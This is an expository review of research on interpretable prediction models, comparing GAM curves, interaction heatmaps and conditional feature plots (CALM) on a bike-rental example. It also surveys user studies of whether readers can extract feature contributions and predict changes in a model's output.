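# Can people read conditional feature plots? Evidence on extracting feature contributions and predicting changes in a model's output

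## What the plots show and what their readers are asked to do

A conditional feature plot shows how one input of a prediction model raises or lowers the model's output, with a separate curve for each of several conditions on the other inputs. Such plots belong to interpretable machine learning, which tries to build or explain prediction models so that people can inspect them. The plots' designers expect a reader to pick the right curve, find the input's current value on the horizontal axis and read off how much that input adds to the prediction. They also expect the reader to work out how the prediction would change if the input changed. Only one small experiment, published in 2026, has tested whether readers can do either task with this kind of plot.

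Much of the work uses the same example, a bicycle-hire scheme. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for drawing feature plots, describes the Bike Sharing data: 17,379 hourly records from the Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012. Each record gives the number of rentals, from 1 to 977, along with the hour, season, temperature, humidity and other circumstances, which are called *features*. A model trained on the records turns any combination of features into a *prediction*, an estimate of how many bikes people will rent in that hour. One feature records whether the day is a working day, which in these data means neither a weekend nor a holiday (*GRANITE*, 2026).

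### One curve per feature

Suppose a model gives each feature a number and adds the numbers up. That is a generalized additive model, or GAM:

$$\text{prediction} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant baseline, $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the feature values, and each $f$ is a curve that turns one feature's value into an amount. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) calls these curves *shape functions*. The amount that a shape function returns at the feature's current value is that feature's *contribution*. A contribution of +50 from the temperature would mean that the temperature adds 50 rentals to the sum of the baseline and the other contributions, not that the model predicts 50 rentals. For a count of bike rentals, the total is the prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, another function turns the total into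 a probability.

The model is attractive because all of it fits on a handful of small charts. A shape function can bend as much as needed to fit the data. In the model of concrete that Lou and colleagues fitted, strength depends almost linearly on the amount of cement and in a much more complicated way on water and age. A reader can still get a feature's contribution from one point on one chart. The drawback is that the curve for the hour has to be the same on every day of the year.

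That is a bad assumption for bike rentals. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) found that demand on working days is highest at 7–9 am and 5–7 pm. At weekends those hours are quiet and demand peaks between 10 am and 4 pm. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns and fits neither kind of day. Gkolemis and colleagues measured this for a neural network trained on the bike data. The averaged curve for the hour has a spread of 122 rentals, which is their measure of how much the hour matters. The effects for individual records typically differ from that curve by 96 rentals, which is nearly as large as the spread of the curve itself.

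The cause is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If the hour did not interact with any other feature, the model's formula would be the sum of a part that depends only on the hour and a part that depends only on the other features. A GAM is built on the assumption that this holds for every feature.

### Two ways to draw an interaction

One remedy keeps the GAM and adds terms for selected pairs of features. The result is a GA2M:

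$$\text{prediction} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d) + \sum_{(j,k) \in S} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

where $S$ is the set of selected pairs. A function of two features does not fit on a single curve, so the usual drawing is a coloured grid, with one feature along each side and a colour in each cell for the amount which that pair of values adds. This is an *interaction heatmap*. ("Heatmap" here means such a grid of two feature values, not the coloured overlay that researchers lay on a photograph to mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier.)

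To find the effect of 8 am on a working day, a reader of the GA2M looks up 8 am on the hour's own curve, finds the grid cell for "8 am" and "working day", uses the legend to turn its colour into a number, and adds the two numbers. Either number can mislead on its own. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) presents a model of the logarithm of bike rentals this way. The hour's own curve has a morning and an evening peak, but adding the interaction with the working day sharpens the peaks on working days and removes them on other days. The hour can also interact with other features. The GA2M that Gkolemis, Kavouras and colleagues (2026) fitted to the bike data in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* has eight terms that involve the hour: its own curve and seven grids.

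The same paper proposes the other remedy, the conditionally additive local model, or CALM:

$$\text{prediction} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i^{(r_i)}(x_i)$$

The superscript is the only difference from the GAM. Each feature may have several shape functions, and the values of the *other* features determine which one applies. A *region* is a set of inputs defined by simple conditions on those other features, such as "working day" or, in the paper's medical example, male patients with a body mass index above 30. A *conditional feature plot* shows one feature's contribution, with a separate curve for each region.

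In its simplest form, the plot for hour has two curves, one for working days and one for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. With five working days to every two days off, a single averaged curve would be at about +141, which is 105 rentals too low for working days and 263 too high for days off.

Both formats let the hour's effect vary with the kind of day. The heatmap puts the working day on a second axis and shows the amount as a colour. The conditional plot draws a labelled curve for each kind of day, so the amount is still a height on the vertical axis, as in the GAM. This is a reasonable intuitive case for the conditional plot, but it assumes a plot with two curves. CALM finds its regions with a small decision tree for each feature, a series of yes-or-no splits. By default it allows two splits in a row, which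 gives up to four curves per feature. With three splits in a row the hour has eight curves, and Gkolemis and colleagues themselves judge that a reader can then no longer answer questions at a glance.

More curves do improve accuracy. The table gives each model's typical error on the bike data (root mean squared error, in rentals per hour) in tests by Gkolemis and colleagues.

| Model | What the reader sees for the hour | Typical error |
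|---|---|---|
| GAM | one curve | 100 |
| CALM, one split | two curves | 74 |
| CALM, two splits (default) | four curves | 62 |
| CALM, three splits | eight curves | 57 |
| GA2M | one curve and several heatmaps | 55 |

The two-curve plot that makes the format look easy thus comes from a model whose error is about a third larger than the GA2M's. A fair comparison of the two formats has to account for this, because the readable CALM and the accurate CALM are different models.

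CALM chooses regions separately for each feature. In the bike model, the temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am on. Moving the hour across that boundary therefore also changes the temperature's contribution, and the hour's plot marks this hidden jump with a dotted vertical line.

### Where the format came from

Statisticians have long drawn the same relationship several times, once per condition. A conditioning plot shows raw data in a series of scatterplots of the same two variables, each restricted to a different range of a third. Machine learning researchers came to the idea because they were dissatisfied with averaged curves.

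The standard averaged curve is the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 and which works for any model. To calculate its value at 8 am, one sets the hour to 8 in every record, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model on each altered record and averages the outputs. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) leaves out the averaging. Its individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve for each record, so readers can see whether the curves agree. With thousands of records, however, the curves cover one another, as Britton (2019) pointed out in *VINE*. Even a reader who can make out two groups of curves can't tell from the chart which feature separates them.

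Britton's method sorts the curves into clusters by slope and then looks for a condition that describes each cluster. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, objected that someone has to choose the number of clusters and that the resulting conditions often fail to separate the clusters cleanly. They started from the conditions instead. Their algorithm tries splits of the data on each of the other features. For each split, it shifts the curves to a common level, so that only their shapes count, and measures how far the curves on each side lie from that side's average. It keeps the split with the smallest total squared distance, then repeats the search within each side. The average curve in each resulting region is a regional effect plot.

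REPID searches for regions one feature at a time and works only with partial dependence. GADGET, introduced by Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, can search for regions that suit several features at once and also works with other kinds of averaged curve. Its opening illustration already looks like a conditional plot of hour of day. On the left, a single average runs through a tangle of individual curves for bike rentals. On the right, the curves are split into working days and other days, each group with its own average.

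A regional effect plot still describes another model, usually one too complex to inspect, and it leaves something out. In the Effector analysis of the neural network, one curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Regional curves raise this to 90.2%, which leaves about a tenth unexplained. *Regionally Additive Models* (2023) built a predictor out of regional curves, and CALM develops the same idea. It trains a complex model only to find the regions, sets that model aside, and fits the curves as the predictor itself. The curves on a CALM's plot are the terms that the model adds up, so researchers testing readers can compare a contribution someone reads off the plot with an exact right answer.

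### Two questions for a reader

A *contribution question* asks how much a feature adds to a given prediction. For example, the hour feature contributes −122 at 8 am on a day off. To find this number, the reader has to select a curve and read its height at one point.

A *change question* asks how the prediction moves when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. If the hour changes from 8 am to 10 am, the bike model's prediction falls by 353 rentals on a working day and rises by 134 on a day off. To answer, the reader has to choose a curve, read two heights from it, subtract in the right order, and check that no dotted line lies between the two hours. A person could well be good at contribution questions and poor at change questions, so it makes sense to score the two separately.

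Both come from a pair of tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* to find out whether a person understands a model. In *forward simulation*, the person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output, and in the original version has to say how to change the input to get a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with 32 undergraduates in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They reversed the second test by showing people an altered input and asking what the model would do with it, because such questions are easier to produce in quantity. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses their version, for models that answer questions about a text, and compares predictions made with and without an explanation.

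The two plot questions do not exactly match forward and counterfactual simulation. A change question is counterfactual simulation as Hase and Bansal define it, but limited to one feature and answered with a number. (It can also be asked in the original direction, from a change in the prediction to a change in the feature, as in "How many hours must pass before the prediction falls by 50 rentals?") A contribution question covers only part of forward simulation. To simulate a model with eleven features, a reader would need to read eleven contributions, each from the correct curve, and add them to the baseline. A question about the hour's contribution tests only one of those readings and does not test the addition.

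A correct answer to a contribution question also proves something different from a correct answer in Hase and Bansal's forward test. There, people were asked about cases other than the ones they had seen explained, so that the explanations could not give the answers away. A feature plot has the contribution printed on it, so a contribution question measures whether people can extract it, which is more modest than insight into the model but not trivial.

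People can also answer correctly from what they already know about the world rather than from the plot. In all these tests, answers are judged against what the model predicts, whether or not the model is right. Hase and Bansal balanced their cases so that nobody could do well by guessing the truth instead of the model's output. With bike rentals, anyone who has commuted can guess that 8 am on a working day raises the prediction, but they are unlikely to guess that it raises it by 246. Questions about amounts are therefore better tests of reading than questions about direction.

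These tasks differ from asking people whether they found a plot easy or felt sure of their answers. A reader who uses the working-day curve for a Saturday will answer +246 instead of −122, an error of 368 rentals, but will find the plot just as easy to read as someone who uses the right curve. Trust is an even less direct measure of reading ability, because a person can trust a model without being able to read its plots, or read them perfectly and conclude that the model shouldn't be relied on.

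Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. On a task about predicting people's income, two kinds of explanation received similar ratings, 5.4 and 5.1, but accuracy rose by 11 percentage points with the first and by a third of a point with the second. The margins of error on those gains were around nine or ten points, and Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled out a link between ratings and correct answers. Still, anyone who wants to use ease or confidence to measure comprehension would first have to show that such a link exists.

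## What each kind of plot can answer in principle

Readers can get an answer from a plot only if the plot contains it. Gkolemis and colleagues take three questions and work out algebraically whether the plots of the GAM, the GA2M and the CALM contain the answers. Their algebra is sound, but it supports a weaker contrast with the GA2M than the one they draw. A feature's contribution is also the least well defined of the answers, although it looks like the easiest to read.

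In full, the CALM formula is

$$g(\text{expected outcome}) = \beta_0 + f_1^{(r_1)}(x_1) + f_2^{(r_2)}(x_2) + \dots + f_d^{(r_d)}(x_d)$$

The superscript $r_i$ is a region number determined by $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$, the values of all the features except feature $i$. On the left, $g$ is a link function, which matters only for yes-or-no outcomes. For those, it turns a probability into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so the contributions are also measured in log-odds.

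The hour's own value never affects which of the hour's curves applies, only which curves other features use.

In a GAM, each curve's height is set so that the curve averages zero over the data, which makes the baseline the average prediction. A CALM has several curves per feature, and Gkolemis and colleagues require only that a feature's curves average zero together, with each curve weighted by the share of records in its region. They decided against centring each curve separately because that would erase the gap in height between the working-day and day-off curves for hour.

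### Three questions, three models

The first question is how much a feature contributed to a particular prediction. In a GAM, the answer is $f_i(x_i)$, which is read from a single curve. In a CALM, it is read from the curve for the region that contains the input. For example, the hour contributes +246 at 8 am on a working day, whatever the weather. In the GA2M, most of the hour's terms are grids, and each grid cell holds an amount that belongs to two features jointly. Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that the hour's contribution in that model is undefined.

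The second test is the change question, with one feature moving by $\Delta x$. In a GAM the change is the difference between two heights on one curve, and it is the same for every record. In a GA2M it is

$$\Delta \hat{y} = f_i(x_i + \Delta x) - f_i(x_i) + \sum_{j} \big[ f_{ij}(x_i + \Delta x, x_j) - f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) \big]$$

where the sum runs over every feature $j$ that shares a grid with feature $i$. The change therefore depends on the values of all those features. In a CALM the change is again the difference between two heights on one curve, provided that the move does not switch any other feature to a new curve.

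Gkolemis and colleagues illustrate this by moving every record in the bike data from 8 to 10 am. The CALM's output changes by −353 on every working day and +134 on every day off. The change in the GA2M's output differs for nearly every combination of circumstances. Excluding the most extreme 5% at each end, it ranges from −430 to −257 on working days and from +54 to +215 on days off.

The third test, a global one, is whether the prediction always rises when the feature rises, whatever the other features are. For a GAM, a reader checks that one curve never falls. For a GA2M, the reader must combine the curve with every row of every grid, which nobody can do by eye. For a CALM, the reader checks that every curve for the feature rises and that every hidden jump goes up. A CALM that passes this check is certain to pass the test, but one that fails the check may still pass the test, since a steep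 rise in the curve can make up for a small downward jump at the same place.

On the bike data, where rentals rise and fall during the day, the narrower test is whether the prediction falls every hour from 6 pm to 11 pm. Both CALM curves fall throughout and there is no dotted line in between, so the prediction falls every hour for every record. In the GA2M, it does so for 97% of working days and 78% of days off.

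For yes-or-no outcomes, the first two answers apply only on the log-odds scale. A contribution of +1 moves a probability of 50% to about 73%, but a probability of 90% only to about 96%. Someone who reads the contribution correctly must also know the starting probability to work out how far it moves. The third test also works for probabilities, because higher log-odds always mean a higher probability.

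### Where a hidden jump comes from

A toy model with two features is enough to produce a jump. Feature 1 contributes $2x_1$. Feature 2 lies between 0 and 1 and has two curves, and the value of feature 1 decides which one applies:

$$\hat{y} = 2x_1 + \begin{cases} x_2 & \text{if } x_1 < 0.5 \\ 4x_2 & \text{if } x_1 \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Suppose $x_1$ moves from 0.4 to 0.6. On feature 1's plot, the curve rises from 0.8 to 1.2, a change of +0.4. But the move also crosses 0.5, so feature 2's contribution switches from $x_2$ to $4x_2$, adding $3x_2$ to the prediction even though $x_2$ itself has not changed. The true change is therefore $0.4 + 3x_2$, which is 1.9 when $x_2 = 0.5$ (from 1.3 to 3.2) and 3.4 when $x_2 = 1$. A reader who looks only at feature 1's curve always gets +0.4, which is right only when $x_2 = 0$.

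On feature 1's plot the dotted line stands at $x_1 = 0.5$. Next to the line is an arrow for the direction of the jump, and the jump also has a range, here [0, 3]. If the range is $[\alpha, \beta]$ and the curve itself changes by $\Delta f_i$, then

$$\Delta f_i + \alpha \;\leq\; \Delta \hat{y} \;\leq\; \Delta f_i + \beta$$

An upward arrow means the prediction changes by more than the curve shows, and a downward arrow means it changes by less. A double arrow means the change could be larger or smaller, depending on the other features.

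The arrow shows only the direction of the jump, so the prediction can move the other way. If the curve falls by 100 across a line and the jump adds between 36 and 334, the arrow points up, but the change in the prediction could be anywhere from a fall of 64 to a rise of 234.

The range of 36 to 334 rentals comes from the bike model. The hour's plot has a dotted line at 6.5, where the year and the temperature both switch curves. To work out the change between 6 and 7 am, a reader can take the change on the hour's curve and add an amount somewhere in that range. The range is 298 rentals wide, nearly as large as the whole drop between 8 and 10 am on a working day.

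The range would be even less useful if it included zero. If $x_2$ in the toy model ran from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the jump could be anywhere from −3 to 3, and the double arrow would not show whether the prediction rises or falls. At $x_2 = -0.5$, for example, the prediction would fall by 1.1 even though feature 1's curve rises by 0.4.

### How much of the contrast survives

When a move crosses a dotted line on a CALM plot, a reader can still calculate the exact change in the model's output if they have the plots and current values of the other features that switch curves. Gkolemis and colleagues write that a CALM allows no exact answer for such a move, but that is true only for a reader who has just the one plot. Their proof includes the amount this reader is missing, which is the height of each switching feature's new curve minus the height of its old one, at that feature's current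 value. For the move from 6 to 7 am, a reader who knows the temperature and the year can take two readings from each of their plots and add the differences to the change on the hour's curve, which makes six readings in total.

Much the same is true of the GA2M. Its answers for 8 to 10 am spread out because the calculation runs over thousands of records with different weather and seasons. For any *one* record, with all the interacting features known, the change is a single exact number. To get it by hand, a reader needs two readings from the hour's curve and two from each of the seven grids, sixteen in all, and has to convert the fourteen grid readings from colours to numbers. The two models therefore differ in how much work they require. A CALM takes two readings when there is no line in the way and six for the move from 6 to 7 am, while the GA2M takes sixteen. This fits with the one experiment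 on conditional plots, in which Gkolemis and colleagues had 25 people use both formats. They answered 54% of the questions correctly from conditional plots and 34% from heatmaps.

The GA2M gives a range of answers because it lets the effect of the hour vary with the other interacting features, so the spread is also not error. A CALM with only two curves for the hour can't do this, so it gives the same number for every working day. The midpoints of the GA2M's two ranges are about −344 and +135, close to the CALM's −353 and +134, so both models have learned roughly the same typical effect. If the morning drop in rentals really is larger in some conditions than in others, the CALM's single number is easier to read because the model leaves that variation out. The GA2M predicts rentals more accurately overall, so some of the variation is probably real, though overall accuracy doesn't prove that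 for this particular two-hour change.

The single number is still useful to someone auditing the model, because it gives a true statement about everything the CALM will do on working days, which nobody can get from seven grids by eye.

### One prediction, several contributions

The first test, on contributions, has a deeper problem because the same predictions can be drawn in two ways that give a feature different contributions. If feature 2 in the toy model takes only the values 0 and 1, a second drawing can give feature 2 one curve, $x_2$, and feature 1 two curves: $2x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$, and the same line with a step of 3 at $x_1 = 0.5$ when $x_2 = 1$. At $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 1$, both drawings give a prediction of 5.2, but feature 1's contribution, before centring, is 1.2 in the first and 4.2 in the second.

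The jump moves too. In the second drawing, the step is visible on feature 1's own curve, and a reader who follows the curve for $x_2 = 1$ from 0.4 to 0.6 gets the correct +3.4 without any dotted line. The line is now on feature 2's plot, because changing $x_2$ switches feature 1 to its other curve. (With $x_2$ free to take any value between 0 and 1, the step would need a different height for each value, so no small set of curves for feature 1 could reproduce it exactly.)

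Both drawings are valid CALMs, so the training procedure has to choose one. An interaction makes the effects of both features vary, so the procedure usually generates a candidate split of each feature on the other. It then keeps the split that brings the CALM closer to the complex reference model and discards the other as redundant. In the bike model, this left the hour with two curves, one for working days and one for other days.

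Gkolemis and colleagues tested how stable such choices are by refitting the CALM five times, each time on 80% of the data. Of the 376 features in their 24 datasets, 71% got the same conditions in all five fits, including features that stayed unsplit. For the rest, a reader could see the same feature's effect divided differently in the plots from two refits.

Even with the splits fixed, different plots can give the same predictions. If five days in seven are working days, we can raise the hour's working-day curve by 20 rentals and lower its day-off curve by 50, then offset this in the working-day feature's own plot by subtracting 20 on working days and adding 50 on days off. Both features still average zero and every prediction stays the same, but the hour's contribution at 8 am changes from +246 to +266 on a working day and from −122 to −172 on a day off. Gkolemis and colleagues acknowledge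 in their appendix that their centring rule allows such changes. Centring each curve separately would prevent them, but it would also remove the gap between the curves' average levels, which they wanted to keep.

The answers to change questions stay the same. From 8 to 10 am, the working-day curve still falls by 353 and the day-off curve still rises by 134. Any two drawings of the same model must show the same change in the prediction, because it is a change in the model's output, whereas a contribution depends on the drawing. A test can still mark a reader's answer about a contribution right or wrong, but only for the drawing they were shown, and a correct answer is not evidence that they have found *the* effect of the hour.

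Gkolemis and colleagues prove that a GA2M has no proper contributions, because a true interaction can't be split into parts that each depend on only one feature. A CALM doesn't meet that standard either, since the contribution of 8 am depends on the kind of day. The researchers also note that a GA2M does allow contributions that depend on other features, for example by assigning each grid wholly to one of its two features, but object that such a choice is not unique. The CALM's training procedure makes a very similar choice when it keeps one of two possible splits. Making the choice before the reader sees the plot is convenient for the reader but doesn't make the result unique.

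### Rules for dividing a pairwise term

Researchers have proposed several principled rules for making the choice. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show four versions of a model with two yes-or-no features. The versions have different curves and grids, and the interaction looks like AND in one, OR in another and exclusive or in a third, yet all four make identical predictions. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the same problem, in which a grid can absorb a feature's own curve without changing the output.

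Both papers address this with the functional ANOVA, which splits a function so that each grid holds only what single-feature curves cannot express. The algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues moves the average of each row and column of a grid into the matching feature's curve, and repeats this until every row and column averages zero. On real datasets, the curves before and after this process sometimes contradicted each other.

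The functional ANOVA assigns part of the prediction to the pair of features jointly. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide that part between the two features. To compute them, one adds the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes with each addition, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. The pair's joint effect is included in the change for whichever of the two features is added second. Each feature gets half of the joint effect because it is added second in half of the orders.

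To compare the rules on the toy model, assume that $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that $x_2$ is 0 or 1 equally often, and that the two are independent. The average prediction is then 2.25. At $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 1$ the prediction is 5.2, which leaves a difference of 2.95 to divide among the features.

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Left with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, feature 2 split on feature 1 | 0.2 | 2.75 | – |
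| CALM, feature 1 split on feature 2 | 2.45 | 0.5 | – |
| Functional ANOVA | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley values | 1.325 | 1.625 | – |

Every row adds up to 2.95. Feature 1's share varies by a factor of twelve.

The last two rows are less arbitrary than the first two because they treat the features alike, but they depend on the data as well as the model. If $x_2$ were 1 in 90% of the records instead of half, the functional ANOVA would give feature 1 a contribution of 1.55 instead of 0.95 for the same prediction by the same formula. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that one can only interpret effects together with a stated distribution of the data. Shapley values also depend on a "value function", the rule for how the model handles features that have not yet arrived (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022, *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*). One common rule averages over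 records that resemble the present one, and another sets the missing features independently of the known ones. The two can give different contributions when features are correlated. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures* (2022) ties the decomposition to the second rule and to partial dependence plots, instead of using the constraint behind the functional ANOVA.

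None of this arises in a plain GAM. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values under the second rule recover the GAM's own curves, even when the features are strongly correlated. With interactions in the model, a feature's Shapley value also depends on the other features, so plotting the hour's Shapley value against the hour gives a scatter of points instead of a curve. A person can read the hour's contribution for a given record from this plot only if that record's point is marked.

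A computer can get the number with little computation. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), if features interact only in pairs, one random order and its reverse are enough to give exact Shapley values. This works because, as explained above, a feature that arrives second in one order arrives first in the other. However, the software has to suit the model. The documentation of SHAP, a software library for computing these values, states that its explainer for additive models assumes no interactions and gives incorrect answers if there are any. So "undefined" is too strong a word for the GA2M's contributions, which can be found with a rule and a short calculation but are not shown on the plot.

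### What more curves cost

All the CALM readings so far use a tree depth of one, meaning a single split per feature. More splits reduce the error, but in the figures from Gkolemis and colleagues they also add hidden jumps to the plot for hour. For comparison, the GA2M's typical error is 54.8.

| Tree depth | Curves for the hour | Typical error | Hidden jumps on the hour's plot |
|---|---|---|---|
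| 1 | 2 | 73.7 | 36 to 334 |
| 2 (default) | 4 | 62.4 | 8 to 267; −159 to 63; −48 to 70 |
| 3 | 8 | 56.7 | three, all with ranges that span zero |

The jumps add to the difficulty caused by the number of curves. At the default depth, two of the three jumps can go either way, so their arrows give no direction. At depth 3, this is true of all three. If the ranges are simply added up, a move that crosses all the lines at the default depth could add anything from −199 to +400 to what the curve shows, though the true limits may be narrower because the jumps need not reach their extremes together. This affects the third test most, because a reader can confirm that a prediction always rises only if every arrow points up.

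The paper's main illustration pairs the plot of one model with the accuracy of another. It shows the depth-1 model's plot for the hour, which has two curves, under the statement that CALM closes 83% of the gap in error between the GAM and the GA2M. That figure is for the default model, whose plot for the hour has four curves and three dotted lines. Based on the published errors, the depth-1 model closes 58% of the gap. The caption gives the plot's depth, but a reader who takes the picture and the percentage together will think the simpler model is more accurate than it is.

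A deeper CALM can be more accurate than the GA2M. Its error is 52.5 at depth 4 and 48.7 at depth 6, but each feature may have up to 16 curves at depth 4 and 64 at depth 6. A deep CALM can be more accurate partly because a GA2M models interactions only between pairs of features. Gkolemis and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the effect of one feature depends on the signs of two others. On this dataset, CALM explained 99% of the variance and the GA2M explained 71%.

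In another artificial dataset, the effect of one feature changes gradually with a second. The GA2M explained 97% and CALM 96%, but CALM did so by cutting the second feature into four ranges and drawing a separate curve of the first feature for each. As in the toy model, each cut would appear as a dotted line on the second feature's plot. The model therefore represents a smooth effect as a series of sudden jumps, and a small change in the second feature that crosses a cut will change the prediction much more than the same change elsewhere.

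The paper also compares the formats by counting what a reader has to inspect beyond the GAM's one curve per feature. Over 14 regression datasets, CALM at its default depth adds 8.2 curves on average and the GA2M adds 14.3 grids. Over 10 classification datasets, the averages are 7.9 and 15.2. A curve is also simpler than a grid, so CALM's advantage looks larger than the difference in counts. However, a software setting fixes the number of grids at 0.9 per feature, rounded up, regardless of how many the data require, while CALM adds curves only where they help to reproduce the reference model. A GA2M restricted to its most useful grids might have a count closer to CALM's, but the paper doesn't test one. The counts also leave out the dotted lines.

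Where the GA2M improves on the GAM's accuracy by more than a point, CALM recovers about 60% of the improvement. CALM is smaller than the GA2M on average, but larger on some datasets. For predicting the energy use of household appliances, it adds about 35 curves, while the GA2M adds 26 grids, and its error is no better than the plain GAM's by the paper's criterion.

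## Experiments with one curve per feature

When a feature has only one region, its conditional plot is an ordinary GAM curve. Answering any question about a conditional plot therefore involves reading a single curve, and people who can't do that are unlikely to be able to read two or four. In the most informative experiment on this simpler task, people estimated changes more accurately from curves than from bars. However, nearly four in five of those who tried to take part failed a chart-reading test beforehand.

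### Estimating changes from curves and from bars

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of explaining a model that predicts house prices in Boston from 12 features. Each participant saw only one. A full GAM appeared as a grid of line charts. A sparse linear model, which multiplies each of its features by a fixed weight and adds up the results, appeared as a single bar chart of the weights. The third explanation, COGAM (short for Cognitive-GAM), combines the two. It keeps curves for the features whose effects bend most, uses bars for the others and leaves out features that predict little.

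Participants first studied the charts, knowing that the charts would soon be hidden. They redrew the curves and bars from memory and matched unlabelled charts to feature names. Then, with the charts visible again, they answered the change questions, about how much the price rises or falls if a factor goes from *a* to *b*.

How readers calculate a change in the model's output depends on the format. With a curve, they subtract one height from another. With a bar, they multiply the weight $w$ by the change in the feature from $a$ to $b$, which gives $w(b - a)$. If the bar for the number of rooms stands at 4, in thousands of dollars per room, going from five rooms to seven adds $8,000. One participant complained that the bars left "a large portion of the math" to the reader. Another found negative weights confusing, because an increase in the feature then lowers the price.

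The errors were smallest with the full set of curves, larger with the mixture and largest with the bars alone. But people took longest to study the curves and redrew them least accurately. One person said that some of the factors looked little different from random noise. People studied the mixture as quickly as the bars and redrew it as accurately. All three groups matched charts to feature names about equally well (3.2 out of 4 on average) and reported about the same mental effort.

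Slow study and poor recall matter less when readers have the plot in front of them. Study time measured how long people took to memorise the charts, not how long they took to answer a question. Memory matters more when the answer is spread over several plots. For example, working out how the bike model's output changes from 6 to 7 am takes six readings from three plots.

Abdul and colleagues are unclear about how they scored answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the curves' advantage comes from people reading them more accurately. They define the error as the relative difference between the participant's answer and "the model", but they list it among measures of how well people understand the original predictor or the real world. If they compared each answer with the charts that the participant saw, the errors are reading errors. If they used one standard for all three groups, someone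 who read the bars perfectly would still be scored as wrong wherever the true effect is curved, because a bar can only show a linear effect. In their discussion, they attribute some of the errors to the linear model's lack of expressiveness, which suggests that they used a common standard.

Abdul and colleagues report 398 participants, but their three groups have 130, 131 and 120 members, which makes 381. They also contradict themselves on how easy people found the formats to understand. In their statistical test, the bars and the mixture rated *above* the curves, but they call the bars surprisingly hard to understand in the surrounding text and the least easy in the summary. The participants' comments favour the curves, at least for change questions, but the ratings are unusable until someone establishes which direction is correct.

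Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations requiring less mental effort help people form more accurate mental models. The drawings from memory fit that conclusion, but the change questions don't, because people answered them best with the format that took the most study.

### Change questions without curves

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had earlier asked similar questions about models that people worked through by hand, in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They gave 1,000 people three small models with yes-or-no outputs. The decision tree was a flow chart, while the logistic regression and the neural network were worksheets with sums to fill in. Participants worked out the output for one input, then answered a "what if" question about a slightly altered input, with their earlier calculations in view but no blanks for new ones. The table gives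 the share of correct answers among the 930 participants in the analysis. Guessing would give 50% correct answers in each of the first two columns.

| Model | Original input | Altered input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

With the neural network, people's answers about the altered input were no better than chance. They did somewhat better on the original input, where they followed a worksheet through every step. They also spent much less time on the altered inputs, which suggests they reasoned from their first answer instead of starting again.

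These questions are less demanding than COGAM's, because a person can badly misjudge how much an output changes and still be right about whether it crosses the threshold between yes and no.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a larger recent experiment in which 340 people completed 27,600 trials with a chart of linear weights, a decision tree or a combination of the two. Participants did worse when they had to change one attribute so that the model's prediction flipped than when they had to give the prediction itself. Slack and colleagues saw no such drop with decision trees, but they told participants what the altered input was, while participants in *Rules or Weights?* had to find it by reasoning backwards from the output. The same difference exists with a curve, where reasoning backwards means searching along the line for a particular height.

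The weights helped most with a wine dataset whose effects were close to linear, and the rules helped most with a less linear mushroom dataset. Reading a conditional plot takes both kinds of reasoning, because the reader applies a rule to choose the curve and then reads an amount from it. A reader may be good at only one of these.

Unlike those two experiments, *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) tested curves, using the bike data. The researchers recruited 108 people with at least two years of management experience, taught them to read GAM curves and interaction heatmaps, and asked each to write five insights for the manager of a bike hire scheme. The insights scored less than 2 out of 6 on average, though participants rated the models highly for usefulness. Insights earned points for specific detail, links to the business context and the use of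 several variables, but there was no separate mark for reading the plot correctly, so someone who misread a peak by two hours could still score well. Rosenberger and colleagues note that most insights only described the plots, so they may not show how well people understood the relationships.

This leaves COGAM, now six years old, as the main evidence on change questions for plots with one curve per feature.

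### How complicated a curve looks

Abdul and colleagues also wanted to predict how demanding a set of charts is before showing it to anyone. They counted *visual chunks*, the stretches of a curve between one change of direction and the next. A curve with a morning peak, a midday trough and an evening peak has three turning points and therefore four chunks. The predicted load of a whole display is proportional to

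$$\sum_{i} (n_i + 1) + \alpha L + \beta B$$

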